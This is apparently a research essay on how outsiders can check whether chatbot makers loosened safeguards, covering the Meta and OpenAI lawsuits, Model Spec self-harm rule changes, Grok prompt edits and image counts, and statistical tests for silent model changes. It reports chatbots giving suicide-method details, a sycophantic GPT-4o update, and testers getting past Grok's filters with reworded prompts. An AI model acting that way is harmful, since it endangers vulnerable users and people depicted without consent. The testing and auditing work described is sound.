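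The appeal could also test whether a court may restrict what a chatbot talks about. Biedscheid declined to order changes to infinite scroll and autoplay, partly because they might conflict with the First Amendment or with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. He did not discuss either law in his passage on chatbots. One possible justification for treating chatbots differently is the distinction Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School drew, when Reuters asked her about the leaked rules, between a platform letting a user post troubling material and producing it itself.

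### Whether the $17 billion settlement covers chatbots

Twenty days after the New Mexico judgment, Meta agreed to settle a separate case in federal court in Oakland, California. The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that the agreement would resolve claims by 47 states, pay them $17 billion over ten years and bring in an independent auditor. About 30 percent of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar measures and making a matching payment. The agreement still needed court approval when the states announced it.

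The states had accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive, hiding the risks and collecting data on children under 13. The terms listed in NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) follow from those accusations and include a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block at night, restrictions on notifications, no visible "like" counts on minors' posts, and the option of a feed without personalised recommendations. None of the terms is about AI characters. The time limit might also shorten teenagers' conversations with chatbots in the app, but it would not change what the chatbots are allowed to say.

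The settlement is therefore poor evidence about Meta's chatbot safeguards, despite its size. Meta denied the states' allegations, and the agreement ended a trial in which Zuckerberg was expected to testify. The public lost a chance to hear him questioned under oath about how he weighed safety against other goals, though chatbots might not have come up.

### What discovery reaches and what the public sees

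Lawyers can use discovery to obtain much of what a safety team writes, including emails, chat messages, draft rules, test results and launch approvals, but not conversations that nobody recorded. They can also question employees under oath. A company can object that a request is irrelevant or too burdensome, and it can withhold confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. This exception matters because company lawyers often take part in safety decisions, as they did in approving Meta's chatbot rules.

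Meta opposed New Mexico's request for its chatbot records. The state had sued before Meta released the companions, and Meta argued that they were outside the case. In October 2025 Meta also told the court that producing the records was "entirely infeasible" with two months left to gather evidence. Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reports that the state won the dispute at a hearing on 7 November. The public saw the first messages in late January 2026, about two years after Sinha wrote his objection.

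The leak led to changes much faster. Reuters asked Meta about the rules while they were in use, and Meta deleted passages from them the same month. But leaked documents usually come without the surrounding correspondence, and nobody has to answer questions about them under oath.

Even after a company hands over its documents, the public may not see them. Courts commonly issue protective orders, which restrict who may read material that a party has marked confidential. The lawyers on a case may have thousands of pages, while everyone else sees only the passages that came up in open court or that one side attached to a filing and the judge did not seal. Some of what does become public is redacted. The writer's name is redacted from the February 2024 message about Zuckerberg's views, for example, so readers can't tell whether the writer had been in the room with him.

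The lawyers on each side also choose what to quote, so Stone's complaint about cherry-picking would be partly true of almost any filing. Selective quotation is misleading when the missing context would change the meaning. The state's excerpt would be seriously misleading, for example, if the employees who discussed the "Mark decision" had gone on to say that Zuckerberg only wanted to delay parental controls. Meta has the whole exchange and could ask the court to let it file the rest. In his reply to Reuters, Stone disputed the state's portrayal and pointed to other lines in the same papers, but he did not claim that the messages were fake.

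Internal test results can be more informative than messages because they record what a chatbot did. The computer scientist Damon McCoy, an expert witness for New Mexico, cited company tests in which Meta's chatbots broke its content policies up to 67 percent of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. That was the worst result, and testers usually write prompts meant to cause failures, so the figure cannot be read as the share of ordinary conversations that went wrong. Companies also test versions they later fix or never release. To interpret the figure, a reader would need the prompts, the version tested and a record of what Meta did next.

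### The claim that Altman overruled his safety team

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. They alleged that safety staff had demanded more time before the May 2024 launch of GPT-4o for red teaming, which means testing for ways a system could be misused or cause harm, and that chief executive Sam Altman "personally overruled them". In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after long conversations with ChatGPT, alleged in its own complaint against OpenAI that Altman "personally overrode safety objections".

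Much of the Raines' account of the launch, including the compressed tests and the launch party, can be traced to The Washington Post's July 2024 article. The Post's sources described pressure on the safety team, but the article did not report that the team asked Altman for more time or that he refused. This is the most serious part of the allegation, and the Raines' lawyers quoted no message or witness to support it.

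The family may have evidence that isn't in the complaint, since lawyers don't have to set out all their evidence when they start a lawsuit. California's rules also let them make allegations that they expect to support through discovery, provided they identify them as such. Until that evidence appears, the allegation shows only what the family intends to prove.

The parts of the Adams complaint that repeat the Post's reporting are not independent evidence, and neither are news reports that repeat the complaint. The complaint would add evidence only if its lawyers had found a new witness or document. Devin Kim's complaint against xAI differs because he describes meetings he attended.

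New Mexico's lawyers were also arguing for one side, but they could quote messages Meta's employees had written at the time. The "Mark decision" message is second-hand and ambiguous, but it is better evidence than an allegation from an unknown source. Meta can be asked who in GenAI leadership cited Zuckerberg and what he had told them.

OpenAI denies that it cut corners on safety before the launch. Evidence from discovery could support or contradict either side's account. The most useful records would be any written request for more time, the reply to it, and the Safety Advisory Group's notes on the launch. If safety staff asked for more time in a meeting and nobody took notes, the families would need testimony from someone who was there.

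## Published behaviour rules and change logs

OpenAI publishes the rules it wants ChatGPT to follow and keeps old versions online, so anyone can check for weakened rules without needing a leak or a lawsuit. In October 2025, Adam Raine's parents amended their lawsuit over his death, comparing three versions of the rules and arguing that OpenAI had twice weakened ChatGPT's protections against self-harm. *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025) reports that the amendment changed their case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages.

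Comparisons based on published rules and change logs are limited because these documents record what a company says it intended, and the chatbot may behave differently.

### OpenAI's self-harm rules in three versions

| Version | Harmful requests | Users in distress |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines of July 2022 | Refuse content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, for example with "I can't answer that" | Not mentioned in the passage the family relies on |
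| Model Spec, 8 May 2024 | ChatGPT "must not encourage or enable self-harm" | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, give crisis resources, and do "not change or quit the conversation" |
| Model Spec, 12 February 2025 | The same ban, plus advice to seek immediate help if the user is in imminent danger | Longer guidance on empathy, and "never change or quit the conversation" |

The family's *First Amended Complaint*, by Edelson PC, reproduces the 2022 passage and claims it required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide or self-harm, including when users said they were suicidal. The passage is narrower. It covers requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, and someone who writes that he wants to die isn't obviously asking for that. In the passage, "you" should take on the task and "the Assistant" should refuse, which suggests OpenAI wrote it for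 the people who produced example answers for training. A cautious trainer might still have written a refusal for every mention of suicide, so the family could be right about what ChatGPT learned.

The lawyers also say the refusal rule applied from July 2022 until May 2024. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI had updated the guidelines in December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT's launch, although they still carried the July date. OpenAI released them in February 2023 and published its next rules in May 2024. The public record therefore doesn't show when OpenAI stopped using the refusal rule.

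OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) bans encouraging or enabling self-harm, and neither users nor outside developers can override that rule. Its advice to stay in the conversation is only a default, and a reminder of the ban follows it. The family's lawyers describe the opposite priorities, writing that engagement became "the primary directive". Their press summary, *News Alert* (2025), calls the ban secondary.

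Ostrovsky describes OpenAI's February 2025 change as a new list of "disallowed content" that left self-harm out. The lawyers' account, that OpenAI removed self-harm from this category, is less accurate because the 2024 version had no category with that name. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the self-harm ban appears elsewhere in the same words and has "Platform" authority, the highest level, as does the rule on copyright. The mental health advice has the lower "User" authority, so the ban should take precedence if the two conflict.

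OpenAI's ban on ChatGPT helping with suicide applies whether or not death is imminent. OpenAI illustrated the ban with a user asking about painless ways to die, and the approved answer is a refusal with words of support and a crisis line. *News Alert* incorrectly claims that OpenAI downgraded the ban to an instruction to take care, so that ChatGPT could help as long as death was not imminent.

The lawyers also misdate the ban on ChatGPT asking users to clarify their intent. They attribute it to the rushed 2024 rules, but OpenAI added it in 2025, in a passage about illicit behaviour. The 2024 version encouraged clarifying questions when a request was markedly unclear.

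The family's claim about the instruction to stay is better supported. OpenAI told ChatGPT not to change or quit the conversation, and in February 2025 it strengthened "should not" to "should never". The 2025 text contains a long account of how to keep listening, where the 2022 text had a short refusal.

### Whether staying in the conversation was less safe

The family sees the new instruction as a way to keep users talking. Their lawyers say many of Adam's exchanges follow a pattern in which ChatGPT acknowledges the emotion, reassures the user and continues the conversation. They quote no OpenAI document that gives engagement as the reason for the change.

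The instruction could also protect users, since a refusal can shut out someone in distress. In one of the wrong answers in the February 2025 version, the assistant says it is uncomfortable with the subject and suggests another.

But OpenAI also marked as wrong a reply in which the assistant said it was not a therapist, encouraged the user to find one and gave a crisis line. OpenAI did not explain the problem, which may have been the cold tone. Expert opinion did not clearly support OpenAI's judgement. The family's lawyers cite a September 2025 open letter in which a group of clinicians recommended a very similar reply. They wanted ChatGPT to answer suicidal users at once with "I am not a human and cannot provide the support you need" and direct them to trusted people or a crisis line.

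Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, told Ostrovsky that the rules contradicted each other because ChatGPT had to continue the conversation without enabling self-harm. On paper they are compatible, since a chatbot can keep listening and still refuse to discuss methods. A better argument for the family is that an instruction never to quit could lead users into long conversations, where the ban on enabling self-harm may have been less reliable. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which OpenAI published on the day the family first sued, says that the company's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". OpenAI wrote that it had learned this "over time", so it is unclear whether it knew when it wrote the instruction.

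In the same post, OpenAI said that its goal was not to hold people's attention and that it had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with supportive language. That would put the change more than a year before GPT-4o and weaken the claim that OpenAI made the change for that launch. OpenAI has published no rules from 2023 that would confirm the date. The first Model Spec provides some indirect support for it, because OpenAI said there that parts of the document were based on guidance already used in training.

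OpenAI did not respond to Ostrovsky's request for comment on the amended complaint. In the answer it filed in court in November 2025, it denied causing Adam's death and blamed his misuse of ChatGPT. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

### Whether the rules changed what ChatGPT did

The family's lawyers write that OpenAI "reprogrammed" ChatGPT through the May 2024 rules. OpenAI published those rules as a first draft and said it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form". It released GPT-4o five days later. Earlier documents may have shaped the model with some of the same guidance, but the publication date doesn't establish when ChatGPT's behaviour changed.

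The February 2025 revision has a similar problem. According to *News Alert*, Adam had a few dozen chats a day in January, and 1.6% of them contained self-harm language. By April he had 300 a day, and the share had risen to 17%. The lawyers attribute the increase to the revision. The increase could also reflect Adam's worsening condition, or one of the updates OpenAI made to GPT-4o under the same name. OpenAI did not announce whether or when it had trained the model in ChatGPT on the new text.

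The lawyers' chronology also makes it harder to blame the revision. They say ChatGPT was giving Adam technical information about suicide methods in January, before the revision and against the ban then in force. They say it later offered to help him write a suicide note, which the ban should also have prevented. Some of the most serious conduct they describe therefore looks like a failure to follow the written rules. That could still support a claim that the product was defective, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI caused the harm by rewriting the rules.

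OpenAI's test results show that a model's compliance with the same ban can vary with the number of prompts in a conversation. The complaint cites the GPT-5 system card, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on a self-harm test with one prompt per conversation and 73.5% when the test used several rounds of conversation. The Model Spec gave no indication of this difference.

Filters don't appear in the Model Spec either. The lawyers say OpenAI's moderation tool gave a self-harm risk of 0% to the last photograph Adam uploaded, on the day he died. In its August 2025 post, OpenAI said that its filters sometimes underestimated the severity of content and that it was adjusting the thresholds, but it didn't give the old or new values.

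OpenAI has acknowledged a gap between its rules and its models' behaviour since ChatGPT's early months. In 2023 Fortune quoted the company's admission that fine-tuning sometimes "falls short of our intent". The February 2025 Model Spec includes the sentence "Our production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". OpenAI repeated this sentence in the 11 April edition of the *Model Spec* (2025) and again in October. *SpecEval* (2025) measures the gap by testing how closely models conform to their developers' published rules.

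### Later revisions and the state of the case

OpenAI published a new edition of its *Model Spec* on 27 October 2025, five days after the family filed the amended complaint. The new edition extended the mental health guidance to signs of delusion and mania, and added a section meant to discourage users from becoming isolated or relying emotionally on the chatbot. In December, OpenAI added principles for users under 18. These revisions tightened the written rules but did not restore the short refusal the family wanted.

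OpenAI keeps old versions of the Model Spec and summarises its reasons for major updates, but the summaries can be too general to explain a particular change. In a note added to *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI said the February 2025 update reinforced its commitment to customisation, transparency and intellectual freedom while keeping guardrails against real harm. The note does not explain why "should not" became "should never" in the passage on mental health.

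The Raine case is now part of a large group of lawsuits in San Francisco, and is listed alongside others in *Order Re* (2026), a court order on coordinating the cases. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) counted twelve cases when the court coordinated them in February. By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The same day, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

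The court may have to decide several questions before anyone argues about the Model Spec at trial. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service", and product liability law traditionally covers products, not services. If the court accepts that description, the Raines could lose their two strict liability claims, though they have also sued for negligence. The court may also have to consider whether free speech law or Section 230 protects a chatbot's answers.

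State attorneys general have since brought similar claims. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, each in their own state's court, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). The attorneys general allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe even though its design endangered children and other vulnerable people.

### Grok's system prompts

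A chatbot receives its system prompt in each conversation, unlike the Model Spec, so the prompt's change history should reflect the deployed product more closely. In February 2025, users found that xAI had told Grok to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, and that xAI removed it when users pointed it out. He also said that xAI deliberately let users see its prompts.

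The instruction showed that one employee could change what Grok told the public, although it did not loosen a safeguard. xAI had no public edit history at the time, so users had to get the prompt out of the chatbot. Their screenshots could not show when the instruction first appeared or who had approved it.

After another unauthorised edit to Grok's prompts in May 2025, xAI began publishing them on GitHub, a code-sharing site that keeps a dated record of every change. The first serious test of that record came in July. On 6 July xAI added a line to the published prompt telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It deleted the line on 8 July, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages on X. To anyone watching the GitHub page, the line appeared to have caused the posts.

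Four days later xAI blamed a different set of instructions, which it said had been active for about 16 hours. They included the line about offending the politically correct that Willison could not find in the published history. If xAI's explanation is right, the change in its log was real, but readers who relied on the log blamed the wrong change. Outsiders couldn't easily check the explanation, because they would have needed to run the same version of Grok with each set of instructions.

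The prompt history was even less useful for tracing how Grok came to produce sexual images. The published prompt included the line telling Grok to assume good intent, but a prompt log would not show what material xAI trained on, where it set Grok's image-filter thresholds, or when it opened image editing to everyone on X.

### What the companies publish

OpenAI publishes the most detailed behaviour rules but keeps ChatGPT's system prompts private, while xAI does roughly the reverse.

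| Company | Behaviour rules | System prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Model Spec, with dated versions since May 2024 | Private |
| Anthropic | A "constitution" for Claude, with a much longer version since January 2026 | Published with dates and older versions, but only for some uses |
| xAI | An acceptable use policy for customers, without detailed rules for Grok's answers | Edit history on GitHub since May 2025, with gaps |
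| Google | Short policy guidelines for the Gemini app | Private |
| Meta | Confidential until the 2025 leak | Private for its Meta AI assistant |

OpenAI says the public version of its Model Spec "may not include every detail" but is fully consistent with the behaviour OpenAI intends. The February 2025 version also bars ChatGPT from revealing system messages or "non-public OpenAI policies". OpenAI could therefore relax an unpublished instruction without changing the public document.

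All five companies also publish release notes and system cards, or similar safety reports, for at least some of their models. Release notes often describe changes too briefly to show that a company has loosened its safeguards. A system card describes a model at launch, so it goes out of date if the company later edits a prompt or adjusts a filter.

Outside groups try to fill some of these gaps by saving copies of company pages and comparing them. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. In March 2025 the group noticed that Anthropic had removed from its website the commitments it made to the Biden administration in 2023. Anthropic replied that it still stood by them and would make this clearer on its site.

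The watchdog had caught an unannounced edit, but Anthropic said the underlying policy had not changed. A tracker can also miss a change in behaviour if the published text stays the same. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 was such a change, because the company had altered the training rewards, not the published rules.

### What an adequate log would contain

An outsider checking a loosened behaviour rule needs more than the text of the new rule. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, published after it withdrew the update, supplies much of what else is needed. OpenAI was unusually frank, but it still left some information out.

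| Entry in the log | Why an outsider needs it | What OpenAI disclosed about the GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | To compare behaviour before and after | The days of release and withdrawal |
| Layer changed | To know whether to look at training, prompts, filters or settings | Post-training, including a new reward based on users' ratings |
| Old and new text or settings | To see what became more permissive | The new reward, but not the weights |
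| Products and countries | To test the right version | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, without a list of countries |
| Tests before and after | To see whether the company checked the risk | The kinds of test, with few figures |
| Who approved it | To establish responsibility | No name or job title |
| Recorded objections | To see whether staff had warned against it | Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off |

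OpenAI released the new model despite its testers' doubts because the model scored well on the usual tests and users in a trial liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision. Most change logs have no place for such a warning from testers, and the public learned of this one only because the update failed so visibly.

Companies can announce that they are loosening restrictions without publishing evidence that it is safe. On 14 October 2025 Sam Altman posted on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns. He said the company had now mitigated the serious problems and could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". Edelson PC reproduces the post in the amended complaint and disputes that ChatGPT had been restrictive at all. Altman's post gives a date and a reason, but it doesn't identify the restrictions or the tests that showed it was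 safe to relax them. Readers could judge who was right if they had the old instructions and the test results.

Companies have some good reasons not to publish everything. A user who knows the exact threshold of a filter can adjust a request until it passes. For changes to sensitive settings, a company could publish the date, the type of harm and the direction of the change, and give the details to an auditor. It could also publish a hash of the full text, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. If the company later released the text, outsiders could recompute the hash to confirm that the text was the original.

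Trade secrecy is a weaker objection to publishing rules and prompts than to publishing training methods. OpenAI has dedicated the Model Spec to the public domain, and Anthropic and xAI already publish some of their prompts. The weights in a reward system are more valuable to competitors. One compromise would be to name a reward that went wrong without giving its weight, as OpenAI did in its GPT-4o account.

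How much work a change log takes depends on how many changes it has to include. Engineers may edit prompts and filters many times a week, and most edits have nothing to do with safety. A company could run the same set of disallowed requests before and after each release and add an entry whenever the refusal rate changed by more than random variation would explain. It could also log every edit to the rules on subjects such as self-harm and sexual content. Engineers normally keep a code history already, so the extra work would mostly be testing and writing the public entries.

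The hardest objection to answer is that companies may conclude openness gives their legal opponents evidence. The Raines' lawyers built their claim of intentional misconduct from documents OpenAI had chosen to publish, while New Mexico had to fight Meta in court for the company's chatbot records. Managers might also discourage staff from writing down objections if they knew these would appear in a public log. A confidential record of objections, open to auditors and courts, would reduce that risk. A legal duty to keep the public log would stop companies from gaining an advantage by publishing less than their competitors.

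## Outside tests of chatbots in use

Change logs and rule books record only what a company intends, so outsiders who want to know what a chatbot does have to use it themselves or collect what it has produced for other people. Researchers and journalists did both with Grok in the winter of 2025–26. Their results are strong evidence that Grok was producing sexualised images on a huge scale, but much weaker evidence that xAI had loosened a safeguard. Showing that requires measuring Grok's behaviour in the same way before and after the change, and hardly anyone had measured it before.

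### Counting Grok's images

The best-known figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The nonprofit studied the 11 days from 29 December, when one-click image editing became popular on X, to 8 January, the day before X limited it to paying users. The researchers drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok's image feature produced in that period. An AI classifier, which Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) identifies as OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, picked out photorealistic sexualised images of people. For images of children, the researchers also checked by eye that the person was clearly under 18.

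They counted 12,995 sexualised images in the sample (65%), including 101 (0.5%) that appeared to show children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, that gives about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported the 23,000 figure as one image every 41 seconds. That rate is an average over eleven days, and the pace on any one day could have been quite different.

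The sample is large enough that chance adds little uncertainty to the larger estimate. Its 95% margin of error, calculated from the published counts, is about 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children is based on only 101 images, so its 95% range, about 19,000 to 28,000, is much wider relative to the estimate.

Mistakes by the classifier matter more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate gives its F1 score as 95%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged images that really are sexualised, with recall, the share of sexualised images that the classifier flags:

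$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If precision and recall are equal, the wrong flags and missed images cancel out and the estimate of 3 million stands. But a classifier that caught every sexualised image and was right about only 90.5% of those it flagged would also score 95%, and the true total would be about 2.7 million. With perfect precision and 90.5% recall, the total would be about 3.3 million, so the scale is similar in either case. The manual check should have removed most false alarms from the count of children, but it could not recover images the classifier had missed.

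The definition of "sexualised" has a bigger effect on how to read the total. It covers images of anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, so an invented woman in a bikini counts the same as a real stranger whose clothes Grok removed. Red Hot Cyber's phrase "sexually explicit" is therefore too strong for the whole 3 million. The researchers did not collect the prompts or the original photographs, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell how many images were altered versions of real photographs, how many lacked the subject's consent, or how many started from a picture that was already sexualised.

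The study also can't give a refusal rate, because it doesn't have the prompts and a refused request left no image to sample. Grok could have been refusing half of these requests or none of them. The study has no data from before X introduced one-click editing to use for comparison. It shows that whatever safeguards Grok had were letting these images through, but not when xAI changed a safeguard or who decided to.

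The researchers ran one small test of X's moderation. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in their sample, or about 29 images, were still accessible on X. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* applies the percentage to "the images" generally, which is a far larger claim. According to Engadget, some pictures stayed available at their direct URLs even after X had removed the posts.

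### One comparison over time

The New York Times (2026) made its own, more conservative estimate of 1.8 million posts with sexualised imagery of women. The newspaper examined nine days of posts, according to Klasfeld's *Saturday Rewind* (2026). AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, had already published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), an analysis of more than 20,000 images and 50,000 user requests. It repeated the image count two weeks later in *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026).

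| Study | Dates of the images | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, first count | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% of images |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Photorealistic people in sexual situations, underwear or swimwear | 65% of images |
| The New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised imagery of women | At least 41% of posts |
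| AI Forensics, second count | 13 to 14 January | People in minimal attire | Below 10% of images |

Of the counts here, only the two by AI Forensics can be compared over time, and they show Grok's output on X becoming much less sexualised. AI Forensics takes this as a sign that X had installed some safeguards. That is probably right, but the second count began before 14 January, when X announced its ban on undressing real people. X may have tightened its filters a few days before the announcement. It had also limited the feature to paying users on 9 January, which may have driven away many of the people asking for bikini images. In that case, the sexualised share would have fallen even if Grok still complied with such requests as often as before.

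Estimates of how fast Grok produced sexualised images are even harder to compare. The Christian Post's *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged in 2025* cites a December estimate by Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, of one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute. Bloomberg reported nearly 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour in early January, or about 112 a minute, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate's figure works out at 190 a minute. Each group counted different things in a different way, so nobody can say how much of the apparent increase is real, though some of it surely is, given how fast the trend spread.

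### Retests after X's restrictions

After X announced its January limits on the @Grok account, nine Reuters reporters tried to get sexualised pictures of real people from Grok. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports that Grok sometimes complied even when the reporters said the person did not consent.

According to TechStory, the six male and three female reporters submitted 98 prompts using photographs of fully clothed colleagues and friends. In the first round, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had described the person as especially vulnerable, for example as a survivor of abuse, and in 17 they had said the picture would be used to degrade the person. In a second round five days later, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts.

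These tests had a known number of attempts, which the studies of posted images could not provide. Compliance fell from 82% to 67% between the rounds, but this is weak evidence that xAI was tightening its safeguards. With so few prompts, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten even if nothing had changed, and that calculation assumes the two sets of prompts were equally difficult.

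The comparison with competitors is firmer. Malwarebytes, a security company, noted in its account of the test that chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused identical prompts. Those companies had evidently found a way to make their chatbots refuse. X and xAI did not give Reuters a detailed answer, and xAI repeatedly sent an automated reply, "Legacy Media Lies."

X could argue that its promise did not cover what the reporters tested, as it could with Gizmodo's experiment on the Grok site. AI Forensics' second report also says that Grok's own website and app would make far more explicit images, including full nudity, than the account on X.

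Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) covers more of the product. The American nonprofit, which reviews media and technology for families, tested Grok from November 2025 to 22 January 2026. Its testers set up accounts for users aged 13 to 17, some with true ages and some with false ones. They used the iPhone app, the website and the @Grok account, on free and paid plans, with Kids Mode on and off. They avoided elaborate tricks that most teenagers would not know.

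Common Sense Media rated the risk to teenagers "unacceptable". The website did not ask for a user's age, and in the app a teenager could get the adult version by giving a false date of birth. Kids Mode still allowed sexualised images. Good Rudi, the only companion meant for teenagers, began to answer in the voices of the adult companions and produce explicit content in long conversations. A test of one prompt per conversation would have missed this failure, much as OpenAI's single-prompt self-harm tests missed GPT-4o's weakness in longer exchanges.

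The testers tried Grok again on 15 January, after X announced its restrictions, and found it "relatively easy" to get revealing deepfakes with a free account. X had blocked phrases such as "put her in a bikini", but less obvious wording worked. "Relatively easy" could mean two attempts or ten, so a later tester would struggle to say whether Grok had improved. The assessment is more useful as a list of safeguard failures, and several of them, such as the missing age check, can be shown without statistics.

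Later reports suggest that the problem continued. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that an investigation found explicit images on Grok's platform in June, although a site can still host old images after its generator stops making new ones. In September the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported that Grok had let users generate child sexual abuse material, according to a New York Times article summarised in Hutchinson's *X continues to host CSAM content* (2026).

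### How to measure a loosening

A tester who suspects that a company is about to make its chatbot more willing to undress people in photographs would write a fixed set of disallowed requests that differ in subject, wording and difficulty. She would run them all before the change, save the complete answers, and run them again afterward from the same kind of account, in the same country and through the same app or website.

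She also needs to write a scoring rule before she sees any results. A chatbot can refuse outright, produce a harmless picture (the same woman in a winter coat, say) or produce the forbidden one. If she counts the harmless picture as a refusal in March and as compliance in May, her results will show a change even if the chatbot behaved the same way. The people scoring the answers shouldn't know which period an answer came from. If she uses an AI classifier, she should keep the same version or rescore the old answers with the new one, since a company can update the classifier too.

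Chatbots also answer the same request differently from one attempt to the next, so she has to ask how large a difference chance could produce. The standard formula for comparing two rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, gives the number of prompts $n$ needed in each period:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $\bar{p}$ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size. If the refusal rate falls from 95% to 90%, $\bar{p}$ is 0.925, the top of the fraction is about 1.086 and the bottom is 0.0025. She therefore needs about 435 prompts in each period. Detecting a fall from 95% to 80% would take about 76 prompts per period, while detecting a fall to 94% would take more than 8,000.

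A drop in the refusal rate from 95% to 90% doubles the share of disallowed requests that the chatbot doesn't refuse, from 5% to 10%. On a service with millions of users, that could mean many extra pictures, and the 98 prompts in Reuters' test would be far too few to detect the change.

The 435 prompts have to be independent, so repeated runs of the same prompt don't count toward the total. A tester who ran 87 prompts five times each would have 435 answers, but answers to the same prompt tend to be similar. If their correlation were 0.5, the 435 answers would carry about as much information as 145 independent ones. Repeated runs are still worth doing because they show which prompts the chatbot treats inconsistently.

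Using the same prompts in both periods can reduce the number of prompts needed, because each prompt's two results can be compared directly. If 6% of prompts switched from refusal to compliance and 1% switched the other way, the net fall in refusals would again be five points, but about 218 prompts would be enough to detect it. Running the test every week at the 5% significance level would produce, on average, between two and three false alarms a year for a chatbot that never changed, so continuous monitoring needs a stricter threshold.

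### Detecting a silent change

Chen, Zaharia and Zou put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in an early comparison of this kind, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). GPT-4 became stricter, answering 21% of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2% to 8%. The change in GPT-4 was far too large to be chance, but the change in GPT-3.5 was only borderline statistically significant with 100 questions.

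An early version of their paper reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. A model that had switched from nearly always guessing "prime" to nearly always guessing "not prime" would get that result without having lost any ability. Similarly, safety testers who use only forbidden requests cannot tell a chatbot that has learned to recognise abuse from one that now refuses everything, so they need to include some permitted requests.

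More recent methods test for any change in a model, whether or not it affects safety. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin collect several answers to each prompt from two versions of a model and calculate whether both sets could plausibly come from the same model. They applied the test to 31 services that sell access to Meta's Llama models, whose originals anyone can download. Answers from 11 of the services differed detectably from those of the originals.

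Running that test every day on many models would be expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper test that requests a single token (a word or part of a word) and records the probabilities the model assigns to the possible choices. Small shifts in those probabilities can reveal as little as one step of further training. Many services don't disclose them, so *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), by the same group, uses prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two tokens, where a slight change to the model can change which one it outputs.

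An alarm from any of these tests shows only that something has changed. A company might have moved the model to cheaper hardware, which would set off the same alarm as weaker refusals. These methods also work best through the interfaces that companies sell to software developers, so they could miss a relaxed filter in an app for the public. An inexpensive daily check could still show a tester when to run the full set of 435 prompts and give her a specific date to ask the company about.

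### Why few testers have a baseline

Outside testers usually can't test earlier versions of a chatbot, because an app normally gives users only the version the company is currently running. Chen and colleagues could compare two versions of GPT-4 because OpenAI kept both available to developers for a time. The xAI worker who recalled Grok complying with about 90% of undressing requests in 2025 left no set of prompts that others could rerun. Reuters' first round of tests would be a better baseline for future comparisons, provided the newsroom kept the prompts and photographs.

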